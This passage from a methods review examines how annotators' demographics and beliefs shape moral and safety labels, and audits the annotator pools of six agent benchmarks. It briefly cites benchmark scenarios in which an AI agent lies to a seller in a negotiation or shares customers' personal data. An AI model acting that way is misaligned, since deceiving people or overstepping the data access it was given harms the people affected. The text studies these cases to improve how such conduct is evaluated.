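No annotator trait had a surviving effect of its own in POPQUORN or the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. The traits tested in the hate speech data included politics and religion, but most of the 15 surviving effects there were features of the text, such as ethnic slurs and vulgar expressions.

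A trait's average effect can hide interactions. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised the ratings of older annotators more than those of younger ones. In the hate speech data, older annotators gave lower ratings than younger ones among conservatives, but higher ratings among liberals.

Maurer and colleagues used D3CODE to partly check whether effects hold in new people. They split its annotators at random into two halves with similar backgrounds and fitted a separate model to each. Care survived in both, which agrees with the earlier analysis but isn't independent evidence, because both analyses used the same ratings. Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both halves. The interaction between living in Egypt and the number of abusive words appeared only in the first half, and anyone who had collected only that half would probably have reported it as a cultural difference.

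We learn little about annotators' backgrounds from the effects that survived alone in the toxic comments, because the answers behind them are almost the same as the toxicity rating. People rated a comment as more toxic if they thought the site should remove it, and as less toxic if they were fine with seeing it.

Some of the contrast between traits and interactions may come from the method. Interactions between traits and text have the precision advantage described above, and the models had no random slopes because fitting them with so many effects wasn't feasible. The surviving interactions with text features are therefore less certain than they look, so a project should treat them as hypotheses to test on its own items. The interaction between ideology and age doesn't have this weakness, since both are traits of the annotator and the annotator intercepts account for them.

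All four datasets concern offensive language in English. None asked people to judge an agent's actions, and only D3CODE measured moral foundations.

### Why a group average says little about one annotator

Even when a gap between groups is well established, applying it to individuals risks the ecological fallacy described earlier. If the gap of 0.15 in the worked example is real and individual baselines have a standard deviation of 0.5, a randomly chosen woman will be stricter than a randomly chosen man only about 58% of the time.

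The fallacy can also lead people to infer a relationship among individuals that doesn't exist. For example, countries with more religious people might have harsher labels because of a national norm that believers and non-believers share. Religion would then predict harshness across countries but not among people in the same country.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested whether knowing people's groups helps to predict their labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans, from the same collection of toxic comments that Maurer and colleagues later analysed. Their basic model took a comment as input and had a separate output layer for each annotator, which learned that person's habits. Another version added a layer shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. In a control version, the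 researchers randomly shuffled people between the groups.

The models predicted labels no better with the real groups than with the shuffled ones. For women's labels, for example, their F1 scores were 62.2 out of 100 with no groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled groups. An F1 score is high only when a model finds most of the labels in each category and raises few false alarms.

This was a hard test of whether knowing people's groups improves predictions, because the model already had examples of each person's labels. If we know that someone has called 15 of 20 comments toxic, learning her age may add nothing. Age could still help predict the labels of someone whose earlier labels we haven't seen.

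In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how annotators would label texts when none of their labels were in the training data. They combined five American datasets on offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations, with 147,297 labels from 2,614 people. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict each label from the text alone, from the text plus the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus the annotator's ID number.

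The four traits slightly improved the model's predictions of how annotators in its training data would rate new texts. The annotator's ID number improved them much more, and adding the traits to the ID number didn't improve them further. The traits made almost no difference when the model predicted the labels of people who weren't in the training data.

This is because the traits had been identifying individual annotators. If a dataset has only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, her profile identifies her, and the model can learn her personal labeling habits. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the gain from traits came mainly from annotators with unique profiles, with no consistent gain where many people shared a profile. Researchers who test a trait only on annotators the model was trained on could easily mistake this effect for a group difference, so the procedure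 ends with a check on new annotators.

Other studies have found that traits do improve predictions. Wan, Kim and Kang (2023), in *Everyone's Voice Matters*, trained a language model to predict how much annotators would disagree about a text, using datasets that included social norms and everyday dilemmas. Information on gender, ethnicity and education improved the predictions, but the model predicted the amount of disagreement, not the label a particular person would give. Orlikowski and colleagues cite work by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which traits improved predictions of individual ratings and ID numbers made them worse, so the result may depend on the dataset and the type of model.

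Neither study by Orlikowski and colleagues tested country, religion, politics or moral values, and all their annotators were American. Their results are a strong reason not to guess someone's labels from age, gender, race and education. They don't show how well a stranger's religion would predict a label on a topic such as abortion, where the survey gaps are far larger.

### Individual habits in moral labels

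In the 21-country study of offensive comments, 39.5% of the variation lay between individuals, so a model should be able to learn a lot from annotators' personal habits. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) confirmed this for moral labels in *Learning Moral Diversity*. Their 23 trained annotators had marked which moral foundations 35,108 tweets expressed, and whether each tweet expressed the virtue or the vice, such as loyalty or betrayal. Three to eight annotators labelled each tweet.

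The researchers added a layer to BERT, an older language model often used to classify text, to adjust its predictions for each annotator. The average F1 score for individual labels rose from 62.6 to 72.8.

| Foundation | Text only | With annotator layer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 67.4 | 75.1 | 7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | 74.9 | 5.2 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | 70.0 | 7.9 |
| Authority | 57.3 | 71.3 | 14.0 |
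| Purity | 56.3 | 72.9 | 16.6 |

Ren and colleagues link the larger gains on the binding foundations to greater disagreement about them, both among these annotators and in society. The larger gains were mostly on authority and purity, as loyalty gained hardly more than care. Authority and purity also started with the lowest scores, so they had the most room to improve.

Much of an annotator's habit may be how readily they use each label. A smaller version of the layer, which only made each category more or less likely for each person, reached 66.8. Replacing what it had learned with a count of how often each person used each category worked about as well. Some annotators often saw harm in tweets but rarely marked anything as fair, so these habits differed by foundation.

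The study doesn't show whether the habits come from moral values. The annotators were identifying moral language, and two people with the same values could disagree about whether a short, ambiguous tweet expresses purity. The original project had recorded annotators' backgrounds and moral foundations scores, but Ren and colleagues couldn't get them. Groups of annotators also worked on largely separate sets of tweets, so some apparent habits could come from the topics they were given. The method also can't predict a new person's labels until they have labelled something.

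To preserve different moral views, a project should keep every label with an anonymous annotator ID, because demographic information can't replace the ID.

### The case for combinations of traits

Single traits may predict so little because they are too crude. "Woman" covers people with very different experiences, and gender might matter in one ethnic group but not in another, which researchers call an intersectional effect. Homan and colleagues make this argument using 1,340 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In total, 252 raters in the US and India judged the conversations, with at least 60 raters per conversation. The researchers' statistical models had random intercepts for both raters and conversations.

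Race and gender had no clear effects on their own, but they did in combination. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to report a problem, while East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than white men to call a conversation unsafe. Raters' reactions also depended on how harmful experts thought the conversation was. For Indigenous raters, the estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose 33 points, from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones. For white raters, it rose 11 points.

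These results rest on small groups, with only 24 East Asian raters (men and women together) and 10 Indigenous raters in the pool. Homan and colleagues call it striking that Indigenous raters without a college education were 3.12 times as likely as white raters to report unsafe content, but the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so the data are compatible with no difference. The models also had no term for country, so the result for South Asian women may partly reflect differences between India and the US.

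Adding combinations of traits improved the models' overall performance only a little. In the main analysis, it raised the share of variation explained without the rater and conversation intercepts from 28.1% to 29.7%. That share also includes differences between phases of data collection, which were the largest differences in the study. With the intercepts included, the share stayed at 60.4%. Measures of how well the models would predict new data improved slightly, and Homan and colleagues acknowledge that models with and without the combinations had roughly the same predictive power.

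Combinations of traits can matter where single traits don't, and the interaction of ideology and age in the hate speech data supports this. But every added trait divides the pool into smaller groups. Two genders, five religions and three political positions make 30 combinations, so a pool of 300 would average 10 people in each. A project should choose one or two combinations that it has reason to expect will matter, and recruit enough people for those.

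### Different values or different readings of the instructions

If a gap passes all these tests, the groups do label differently, but they may share the same values and have interpreted the instructions differently. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, developed a way to look for such differences in interpretation using existing labels, without asking annotators to explain their choices.

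Their method describes each conversation with a list of features, such as "mentions a weapon" or "the model asks a follow-up question". A program then finds a short set of rules that reproduces each annotator's labels. A rule might be "unsafe if the user asks for advice and the model changes the subject". Because everyone's rules use the same features, researchers can list the rules that appear for one annotator and not for another.

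To check the method, Oesterling and colleagues told one copy of a language model to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The rules showed this difference. They are only approximations, since they matched 71% to 83% of the labels from ordinary language-model annotators.

The researchers then applied the method to 350 of the chatbot conversations that Homan and colleagues had studied, and compared each human annotator's rules with rules learned from experts' labels. Some annotators had called a conversation unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, even though the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions should fix this misunderstanding. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered both kinds of reply safe, but the policy didn't clearly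 cover them.

In the van negotiation, the method might show that one group of annotators marks a violation whenever the agent says something false, while another does so only when the falsehood costs the seller money. The project team would then know which sentence of its instructions to examine.

Oesterling and colleagues also learned rules for whole demographic groups and presented the differences as differences in values. In their example, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. But the researchers had just found the policy unclear on whether changing the subject is good enough, so the two age groups may have interpreted the instructions differently rather than held different values. Oesterling and colleagues accept that these two explanations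 are often hard to separate, and that their method shows what people disagree about but not why.

The project can also run an experiment to test whether clearer instructions change the gap between the groups. It gives the new instructions to a randomly chosen half of the annotators in each group and adds $\theta c_i + \lambda x_i c_i$ to the model, where $c_i$ is 1 for people who got the new version and $\lambda$ is the change in the gap. Detecting a change takes many more people than detecting the gap itself. With the 40 annotators of the worked example, the standard error of $\lambda$ would be 0.32, twice that of the gap, so matching the original precision would take 160 annotators.

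The new instructions should clarify the task without dictating the moral answer. They can specify that annotators should judge the agent, not the seller, and assume that the agent knew its statement was false. If the instructions also define bluffing as a violation, the gap may close because annotators are following that definition, and the result won't show whether they had disagreed on the moral question.

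## How to find out who labelled an AI agent's conduct

The tests in the previous section need every annotator's labels and some facts about the annotators. Someone who wants to rely on an agent benchmark usually has only the paper and the downloadable files, and must use them to work out who judged the agents. In four of the six benchmarks from 2026 examined here, the regular judges were a team of six people or fewer. The other two used crowdworkers. None of the six includes information about its annotators' politics or religion, and only one lists the countries they live in.

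### Seven questions to ask

Papers tend to give the number of annotators and how well they agreed in the main text, and describe who they were in an appendix. Searching both for "annotator", "reviewer", "Prolific", "adjudicat" and "excluded" finds most of the available details.

1. What did people's judgments decide? They may have set the labels, corrected a model's labels or only checked a sample.
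2. Where did the project recruit people, and whom did it remove afterwards?
3. How many people took part, and how many judged each item?
4. What are their countries, education, politics and religion?
5. What did they see besides the agent's actions, such as a written rule or a proposed label?
6. Who settled disputes, and which items did the project drop?
7. Does the download contain each person's labels, with an ID that links labels from the same person?

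If the answer to the last question is yes, anyone can count the annotators and see how often they disagreed, even if the paper doesn't report this.

### Six benchmarks from 2026

*LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI agents on 570 computer tasks, such as booking seats at a show from a vague request. A language model judged whether each trajectory was safe, using a criterion written for that task. To check the model, two people judged 216 trajectories, about 3% of the 7,410 expected if each agent attempted every task once.

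People had a larger role in labelling *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,000 trajectories for testing whether models can recognise unsafe conduct. The pipeline that generated the trajectories also labelled them, and five reviewers then read all 1,000 and corrected the labels they thought were wrong.

*AURA-EVAL* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) cut off recorded agent runs at a risky decision and asked 20 models for the next action. Three language models voted on whether each action was safe, and people judged 84 actions as a check. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared business proposals written by single agents with those written by teams of agents. Language models scored the ethics of the proposals, and crowdworkers rated 74 of them.

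In *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a language model wrote an ethical and an unethical trajectory for each task, which fixed the labels in advance. Crowdworkers judged a fifth of the trajectories, seeing only the steps before any openly unethical act. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) covers written answers instead of agent trajectories. A model judged whether each answer broke a clause of a Russian-language professional code, and specialists labelled 1,860 answers to check the model's judgements.

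| Benchmark | Human judges | Judges per item | Who settled disputes | Missing from the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPS-BENCH, Chen and colleagues | Two internal annotators with a background in agent safety | 2 | Nobody; the six disputed trajectories were left out of the comparison with the model | Country, politics, religion |
| ATBench, Li and colleagues | Five computer-science graduate students from the author team | 2 | A third reviewer | Country, politics, religion |
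| AURA-EVAL, Shang and colleagues | A pool of six | 3 | "Calibration reviewers" | Recruitment, country, education, politics, religion, who the reviewers were |
| AI Organizations, Shen and colleagues | Prolific workers in the US, Canada and the UK with English as their first language | 1 | No disputes possible | Number of workers, education, politics, religion |
| *PreAct-Bench* | Prolific workers with at least a bachelor's degree, and a background in the field for law and cybersecurity | At least 2 | Not described | Country, politics, religion, number of workers removed |
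| TenetBench, Anichkov and colleagues | Three "subject-qualified specialists with higher education" | 3 | A fourth person | Country, politics, religion |

People reviewed the label of every item only in ATBench. In the other five, most of the moral judgment lies in the criterion, rubric or writing instruction that a model followed. In the ticket-booking task of LPS-BENCH, for example, the agent must notice that "product leads" could mean several groups, and ask before booking. The criterion already treats guessing as unsafe, so the two annotators only had to check whether the agent had guessed.

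The audit should therefore also cover whoever wrote and approved the criteria. In LPS-BENCH, language models drafted them and people Chen and colleagues call "experts" reviewed them. The public download contains criteria that the team revised after the published experiments, so someone who relabels the cases today may be applying different rules from the two original annotators. The download also omits the records of the human check, so nobody outside the team can look up which six trajectories the annotators disagreed on.

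### How screening and settling disputes change the labels

The PreAct-Bench team removed crowdworkers whose F1 score against the dataset's labels was below 0.3. This filter is harder on lenient workers than on strict ones. Suppose half of the trajectories are unethical. A worker who flags one in six of the unethical ones and no harmless ones scores 0.29 and is removed, while a worker who flags every trajectory scores 0.67 and stays. The first worker may have been skimming, or may object only to the worst conduct. Any project that screens people by their agreement with an answer key has this problem, and should report how many people it removed and in which direction they erred.

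TenetBench shows how much can depend on who settles disputes. Anichkov and colleagues had their specialists label 660 answers to legitimate requests, where a violation should be uncommon. They then calculated the share of violations in three ways:

| How the labels were combined | Share of answers in violation |
|---|---|
| The fourth person's decision, wherever there was one | 13.6% |
| A majority of the three specialists, with the fourth person only breaking ties | 18.9% |
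| Every specialist's label counted separately | 21.3% |

The first two rows come to 90 and 125 answers. The fourth person's decisions therefore removed at least 35 violations that a majority vote would have recorded. Anichkov and colleagues are unusually open about this, and report that a quarter of the ratings on whether a clause was broken went to that one person. Most benchmark developers publish a single figure, so readers can't tell whether settling disputes differently would have changed it.

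Dropping disputed items can also hide disagreement. Shang and colleagues dropped eight of the 251 samples they gave to annotators. In four of these, the user's request was unclear, so nobody could fairly judge the agent's response. The other four had more than one defensible label, which is a worse reason to drop them, since outsiders may well disagree about those items. The effect here is small because all eight concerned what kind of action the agent took or whether it had noticed the risk. The team kept all 84 samples on whether the action was safe.

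What annotators see before they answer can also affect their labels. ATBench's reviewers checked existing labels against the trajectories and changed the safe-or-unsafe label of only 5 trajectories in 1,000. This doesn't establish 99.5% agreement, because people who see a proposed answer tend to accept it. To avoid this effect, Anichkov and colleagues hid the model's verdict from their three specialists. But they showed them a description of how each task was designed to get a model to break the clause, which could have moved all three towards the same answer.

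As a separate check, Li and colleagues also had three graduate students label 50 unsafe trajectories themselves. The students matched the final labels 85% of the time on the source of the risk and on the resulting harm, and 67% of the time on what the agent did wrong. All 50 trajectories had already been classed as unsafe, so this check doesn't measure whether people working independently would agree on the violation label.

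### Why agreement inside a small team is weak evidence

The two annotators of LPS-BENCH gave the same label to 210 of 216 trajectories, or 97%. They would probably agree on between 94% and 99% of similar trajectories. But that range applies only to these two people, who work on the same project and have the same professional background. Having them label more trajectories would not show how a third person from somewhere else would judge.

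The van negotiation shows how far apart the two things can be. Let $p$ be the share of people in one group who call the agent's lie a violation, and $q$ the share in another group. Two people from the first group agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

and one person from each group agree with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

Suppose 95% of AI safety researchers would call the lie a violation, but only 60% of the public would. Two researchers would agree about 91% of the time, while a researcher and a member of the public would agree only 59% of the time. A team that measured agreement only among its own researchers would find the 91% agreement but wouldn't learn how much less the public agrees with them.

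Training annotators widens the gap between what a team measures and what outsiders think. Shang and colleagues' six annotators went over the rubric together before they started, and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 on whether an action was safe. Reviewing the rubric together is good practice if the aim is to apply it consistently, but it also means that the 0.76 partly measures how well the annotators learned the rubric.

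A shared definition can contain a cultural judgment that nobody on the team notices. ATBench's definition of harmful or offensive content includes "politically sensitive material", along with hate speech and threats. Five reviewers who follow that definition could agree perfectly on which trajectories contain such material, but annotators in another country might not consider political content harmful, or might have a very different idea of what is sensitive. Four of the five institutions behind ATBench are in China, but affiliations are a poor substitute for the missing information about where the reviewers grew up and what they believe.

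Publishing their annotators' politics and religion would let these teams describe the pool, but two, five or six annotators are far too few for the tests in the previous section, where detecting a modest gap took about 180 people in each group.

The crowdworker studies reach more kinds of people but have other limits. Agreement on PreAct-Bench averaged only 0.46, and was lowest in cybersecurity (0.36), where annotators needed a background in the field. PreAct-Bench attributes the disagreement partly to real ethical ambiguity, which is plausible. But the workers also had to guess how an unfinished run would end, so two people with identical values could easily have given different answers.

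Shen and colleagues had only one worker rate each proposal, so they can't report agreement between raters. No worker could rate more than 15 of the 74 proposals, so there were at least five workers, and each saw only two or three of the business scenarios. A harsh rating could therefore come from a strict worker or from a bad scenario. The workers rated proposals from teams of agents as much less ethical than those from single agents (0.38 against 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1). Shen and colleagues describe this as lay judgment, but it comes only from English-speaking lay people in three rich Western countries.

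### Violations that follow from a rule

A defender of these benchmarks could argue that most of this doesn't matter for agents. People disagree about whether divorce is wrong, but a Nigerian, a Swede, a Republican and a Democrat could all see that an agent breaks a rule when it deletes a company's files without permission. If so, two careful engineers can label agents' conduct as well as two thousand people from 25 countries, and for less money.

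A narrow pool of annotators is probably fine for plain cases of theft, sabotage or leaking passwords. Pew didn't ask Americans about stealing, because nearly everyone would call it wrong.

But a written rule doesn't remove all the disagreement, even among specialists. Each TenetBench annotator had the relevant clause in front of them, and all three still gave the same answer on whether it was broken for only 75% of the answers they judged. (The form offered four options, including "unclear", which makes full agreement harder than a yes-or-no question would.)

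Rules about permission can also hide a moral question. In one AURA-EVAL scenario, a user wants the agent to share customers' personal data with someone outside the company. Models that at first held back went ahead once the user had approved the sharing in advance and could no longer be reached. Shang and colleagues treat this as a failure. An annotator who gives weight to authority might say that the agent had permission, while another might say that the customers' data was never the user's to give away. They agree on what the agent did but disagree about who is entitled to authorise it. Such disagreement could vary with annotators' culture or politics, though nobody has tested whether it does here.

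Some rules are also broader than most people's idea of wrongdoing. LPS-BENCH counts a clumsy plan that wastes time or money as a safety risk. Outsiders could agree that such a plan is wasteful but find it odd to call it unsafe, let alone unethical.

A project can test how far the defence holds by asking a wider pool of annotators two questions about the same trajectories: "Did the agent break this rule?" and "Did the agent do something wrong?" If their answers to the first question match the original labels, it is fair to report the score as a rate of rule-breaking. Their answers to the second show whether it is also fair to call it an ethics score. None of the six benchmarks made this comparison, and none tested its labels against annotators' politics, religion or culture, although other agent benchmarks may have.

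### Older datasets that recorded traits

This kind of research can include annotators' backgrounds. Social Chemistry 101, a collection of rules of thumb about everyday behaviour, recorded traits of its crowdworkers. So did the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a set of social media posts labelled for offensiveness and implied stereotypes. Its annotators were 63% liberal and 20% conservative, and 82% were White.

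On these figures, if three people drawn at random from that pool labelled a post by majority vote, at least two of them would be liberal 69% of the time. At least two would be conservative only 10% of the time, although conservatives are a fifth of the pool. This matters more for posts that divide people politically.

The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus is a set of comments labelled for the moral concerns they express. Its annotators also lean liberal. Recording this lets anyone who trains a model on the labels know about the imbalance, though it doesn't correct it.

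MFTCXplain (2025) records more about its annotators than any of these. It collected their politics, religion and MFQ-2 scores, which is nearly everything the earlier sections recommend recording, but it left the effect of those traits on the labels to later work.

### What privacy law allows

Projects have a legal reason to hesitate before asking annotators about their beliefs. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing data that reveal someone's political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or racial or ethnic origin, unless an exception applies. One exception is the person's explicit consent. Another covers scientific research, where EU or national law provides for it and the project has suitable safeguards.

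Privacy is no excuse for a paper to omit annotators' education, their country of residence, how many people judged each item or who settled disputes, because Article 9 of the GDPR covers none of these.

Replacing a question about religion with a moral questionnaire such as the MFQ-2 may not avoid collecting sensitive information. Someone's answers about chastity, obedience and loyalty to their country can reveal a lot about their religion and politics, so a project should protect MFQ-2 scores as carefully as direct answers about either.

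Removing names isn't enough to keep annotators anonymous either, because an annotator's combination of traits can be unique in a dataset, as the previous section showed. A colleague could identify someone from that combination, and adding religion and politics would make more annotators identifiable.

A team with only two internal annotators can't report their beliefs anonymously. If a paper reported that one of them was a conservative Christian, everyone in the laboratory would know who it was. Consent is also doubtful when the annotators are graduate students and their supervisor is asking. A small team is better off describing how it chose its annotators, without asking about their beliefs, and paying a larger outside pool to judge a sample of the same items.

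With a larger pool, a project can collect beliefs on a separate form, offer "prefer not to say" for every question, and link the answers to the labels only through a random ID. It can then publish the individual labels with those IDs, but report beliefs only as totals for the whole pool, merging groups of fewer than about ten people. Outsiders can't run the multilevel model on totals, so the project should either run it and publish the estimates, or share the linked file with researchers who sign an agreement to protect it.

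People who decline to answer may be the ones who feel out of place in the pool, such as religious conservatives among mostly secular and liberal annotators. If so, leaving them out would make the pool look more uniform than it is. The project should report how many people declined and compare their labels with everyone else's, which it can do without knowing their beliefs.

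## How to estimate what a different pool would do to the score

Anyone who knows roughly who labelled a benchmark can estimate, with a short calculation, how a different annotator pool would have changed its scores. The calculation shows that a new pool can reverse the ranking of two AI agents, but only if the groups of annotators disagree strongly and one agent commits many more disputed acts than the other. In studies of AI-made images and chatbot replies, changing the pool mostly shifted results by a few percentage points.

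### From the pool to the majority label

Suppose 70% of one group of people would call the van-buying agent's lie a violation, but only 30% of a second group would. If the stricter group supplies 80% of the annotators, the chance that a randomly chosen annotator flags the lie is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. In general,

$$P = \sum_g w_g\,p_g$$

where $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of the pool and $p_g$ is the probability that one of its members flags the item. If some people label far more items than others, $w_g$ should be the group's share of the labels.

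With five annotators, the chance that at least three of them flag the lie is

$$M = 10P^3(1-P)^2 + 5P^4(1-P) + P^5$$

The majority flags the lie 72% of the time when $P$ is 0.62. If the stricter group supplies only 20% of the annotators, $P$ falls to 0.38 and the majority flags the lie 28% of the time. This change of pool lowers the chance that a single annotator flags the lie by 24 percentage points and the chance that the majority does by 43.

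Hiring more annotators from each pool makes the difference larger. With 51 annotators per item, a panel from the first pool would flag the lie about 96% of the time and a panel from the second about 4%. A bigger panel more reliably reflects what most of its pool thinks, so the label depends even more on who is in the pool. A project can avoid this by recording the share of annotators who flagged each item, since the shares stay at about 62% and 38%.

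Oesterling and colleagues learned rules from the majority vote in ratings of chatbot conversations, and found them closest to the rules of Gen Z, college graduates, women and white people, the largest age, education, gender and racial groups in the pool. They suggest adding the smaller groups' distinctive rules to the majority's. But the rules can only make a conversation count as more unsafe, so adding them helps groups that object to more than the majority does, but not groups that object to less.

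### From the label to the ranking

Suppose two agents have done the same tasks. Some of their acts are clear violations that everyone flags, such as stealing a password. Others are contested in the same way as the van lie. Agent X has committed 150 clear violations and 50 contested acts, and agent Y has committed 100 clear violations and 150 contested acts. Each agent's expected number of violations is its number of clear violations plus $M$ times its number of contested acts.

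| Stricter group's share of the pool | Contested acts flagged | Agent X | Agent Y | Agent with more violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72% | 186 | 207 | Y |
| 50% | 50% | 175 | 175 | Tie |
| 20% | 28% | 164 | 143 | X |

The agents' conduct is the same in every row, but the first pool would rank X as the more ethical agent and the last would rank Y higher. This change in ranking isn't just luck in drawing annotators, because the gap of about 22 violations has a standard deviation of only about 6 if each act gets five new people.

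Disagreement tends to cluster, though dividing acts into clear and contested is a simplification. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that annotators of HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, disagreed mostly about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. Majority vote then discarded the views of annotators who drew that line differently from most.

The example also assumes that the same group is stricter about every contested act. If each group is stricter about half of each agent's contested acts, the differences cancel and both agents average 175 violations in all three pools. Republicans and Democrats come close to this pattern on the Pew items, where each party condemns things the other accepts.

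The 40-point gap between the groups is also large, similar to the gap between the American parties on abortion. If the groups instead flagged contested acts 55% and 45% of the time, the majority would flag 56% of them in the first pool and 44% in the last. The agents would then differ by fewer than six violations, which is less than the variation expected from drawing different annotators.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the project draws new annotators for each act. Most of the agent benchmarks in the previous section instead used a small fixed team. If the same five people judge every act, they are the whole pool, and replacing one of them can change a group's share by 20 percentage points.

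### When the pool makes no difference

If the groups flag contested acts at the same rate, the composition of the pool doesn't affect the score. Suppose 60% of each group would flag a contested act. Then $P$ is 0.6 whatever each group's share of the pool, the majority flags 68% of contested acts, and the agents have about 184 and 202 violations in every pool. Individuals would still disagree about each act, so low agreement among annotators doesn't by itself show that a different pool would change the score.

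*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) used 550 raters, mostly in the US and the UK. They read scenarios and chose the preferable of two actions, with ten raters for each scenario. Raters from every demographic group the project recorded were about equally inclined to choose actions that showed a given trait, so a different mix of these groups would probably have changed the overall rates very little.

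That evidence is limited for moral labels because the description mentions age and gender but not religion or politics. Opposite differences on individual scenarios could also cancel out and leave the overall rates equal.

### Redrawing the pool for AI-made images

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) did a version of this calculation with real ratings in *Whose View of Safety?*. Their dataset, DIVE, contains ratings from the same 637 people whose comments Wang and colleagues searched for moral language. The team recruited people in the US and the UK, with similar numbers from each of 30 groups defined by gender, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each person rated how harmful about 50 of 1,000 images were, seeing each image with the prompt that produced it, so each image had about 32 ratings.

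The gender and race gaps described earlier were modest. A randomly chosen woman had a 0.55 probability of rating an image as more harmful to herself than a randomly chosen man did, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The corresponding probability for Black and White annotators was 0.57.

To see whether members of a group share a point of view, Rastogi and colleagues calculated

$$\text{cohesion} = \frac{\text{agreement within the group}}{\text{agreement between the group and everyone else}}$$

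A value above 1 means members agree more with one another than with outsiders. The highest was 1.38, for Black annotators aged 18 to 27, whose agreement was 0.33 among themselves and 0.24 with others. Women scored 1.04 and men 0.98. Only three of the 41 groups and combinations tested were significantly cohesive after a correction for the number of tests, and all three consisted of Black annotators.

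Even among young Black annotators, the most cohesive group, agreement was low enough that replacing one annotator with another would often change the rating. Some categories are also odd. The "East Asian" group included people whom the recruitment platform listed as Middle Eastern, which may be one reason it showed no cohesion (0.98).

The team then simulated what would happen if a project used a different pool. For each image, they averaged five ratings drawn from one group and five drawn from everyone else, and checked whether only the group's average was high enough to count as unsafe. They repeated this 100 times and kept the images that only the group's average marked as unsafe in at least half of the draws.

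Of the 450 images chosen for possible bias, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups of annotators each flagged 24 to 28 (5% to 6%) that the rest of the pool passed. White annotators passed 17 (4%) that the others flagged. Women flagged 9 to 14 more images than men in each category of harm (bias, sexual content and violence), or 2% to 6% of the images in a category. They also flagged most of the images that men flagged.

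These shifts could change the order of two image generators with nearly equal scores, but they are too small to make a safe-looking generator look dangerous. They would probably be smaller still for ordinary images, because Rastogi and colleagues chose images that people disagreed about. The person who submitted each image had already judged it, as had five raters trained in safety policy. Images that two to four of these six people called "unsafe" made up 17% of the original collection and 53% of DIVE.

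The simulation also compares extremes, such as a panel made up entirely of South Asian annotators and a panel with none. Raising their share from 5% to 20% would change the score much less.

The simulation had only about six ratings per image to draw from in each ethnic group. Any five of those six make nearly the same panel, so one or two strict annotators could determine the result for an image. Repeating the draw 100 times doesn't show whether six other South Asian annotators would have flagged the same images. The comparison between women and men is more reliable because each gender supplied about 16 ratings per image.

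DIVE also lets us compare the public with trained staff. By majority vote, the raters trained in safety policy called 24% of the images unsafe, and they missed many of the biased images that the larger pool found harmful. Rastogi and colleagues didn't know the trained raters' backgrounds, so they couldn't tell whether the difference came from the training or from who the raters were. Replacing staff with members of the public might therefore change the score of a developer-labelled benchmark more than adjusting the demographics of a public pool would.

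### Training a model on one group's ratings

A pool can also influence how a model behaves if developers train on its ratings. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot replies to prompts about gender, some of them written to provoke. They said how much they agreed that each reply was toxic, stereotyped, helpful, sensitive or emotionally aware.

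The researchers compared groups using a multilevel model with a random intercept for each participant. The table lists every statistically significant difference. An odds ratio below 1 means the first group was less likely to agree with the description. The last column converts the ratios into percentages for a reply on which the second group is evenly split.

| Description of the reply | Groups compared | Odds ratio | First group's agreement if 50% of the second group agree |
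|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Men and women | 0.82 | 45% |
| Stereotyped | Men and women | 0.79 | 44% |
| Sensitive and open | Conservatives and liberals | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sensitive and open | Black and White participants | 1.58 | 61% |
| Emotionally aware | Conservatives and liberals | 1.27 | 56% |
| Emotionally aware | Black and White participants | 1.44 | 59% |
| Helpful | Ages 51 to 60 and 18 to 30 | 0.59 | 37% |

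Ali and colleagues report that men rated replies "18% less toxic" than women did. The 18% is a difference in odds, not in the ratings themselves, and amounts to 5 percentage points on an evenly split reply. The formula above implies that replacing an all-female pool with an all-male one would lower the chance of a "toxic" majority on such a reply from 50% to 41%. The change would be smaller on replies that most people agree about.

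Seven of the table's 70 comparisons were significant, all with p-values of about 0.01 or less. Chance alone would be expected to produce fewer than one such result, so most of the seven are probably real. Politics and ethnicity made no significant difference to ratings of toxicity or stereotyping, the two descriptions closest to a violation label. Living in Germany instead of the US made no significant difference to any of the five ratings, but comparing two rich Western countries is a weak test of culture.

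The team then trained seven language models on ratings from one group at a time, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups being compared. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results. On a scale from 0 to 100, models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those trained on Black participants'.

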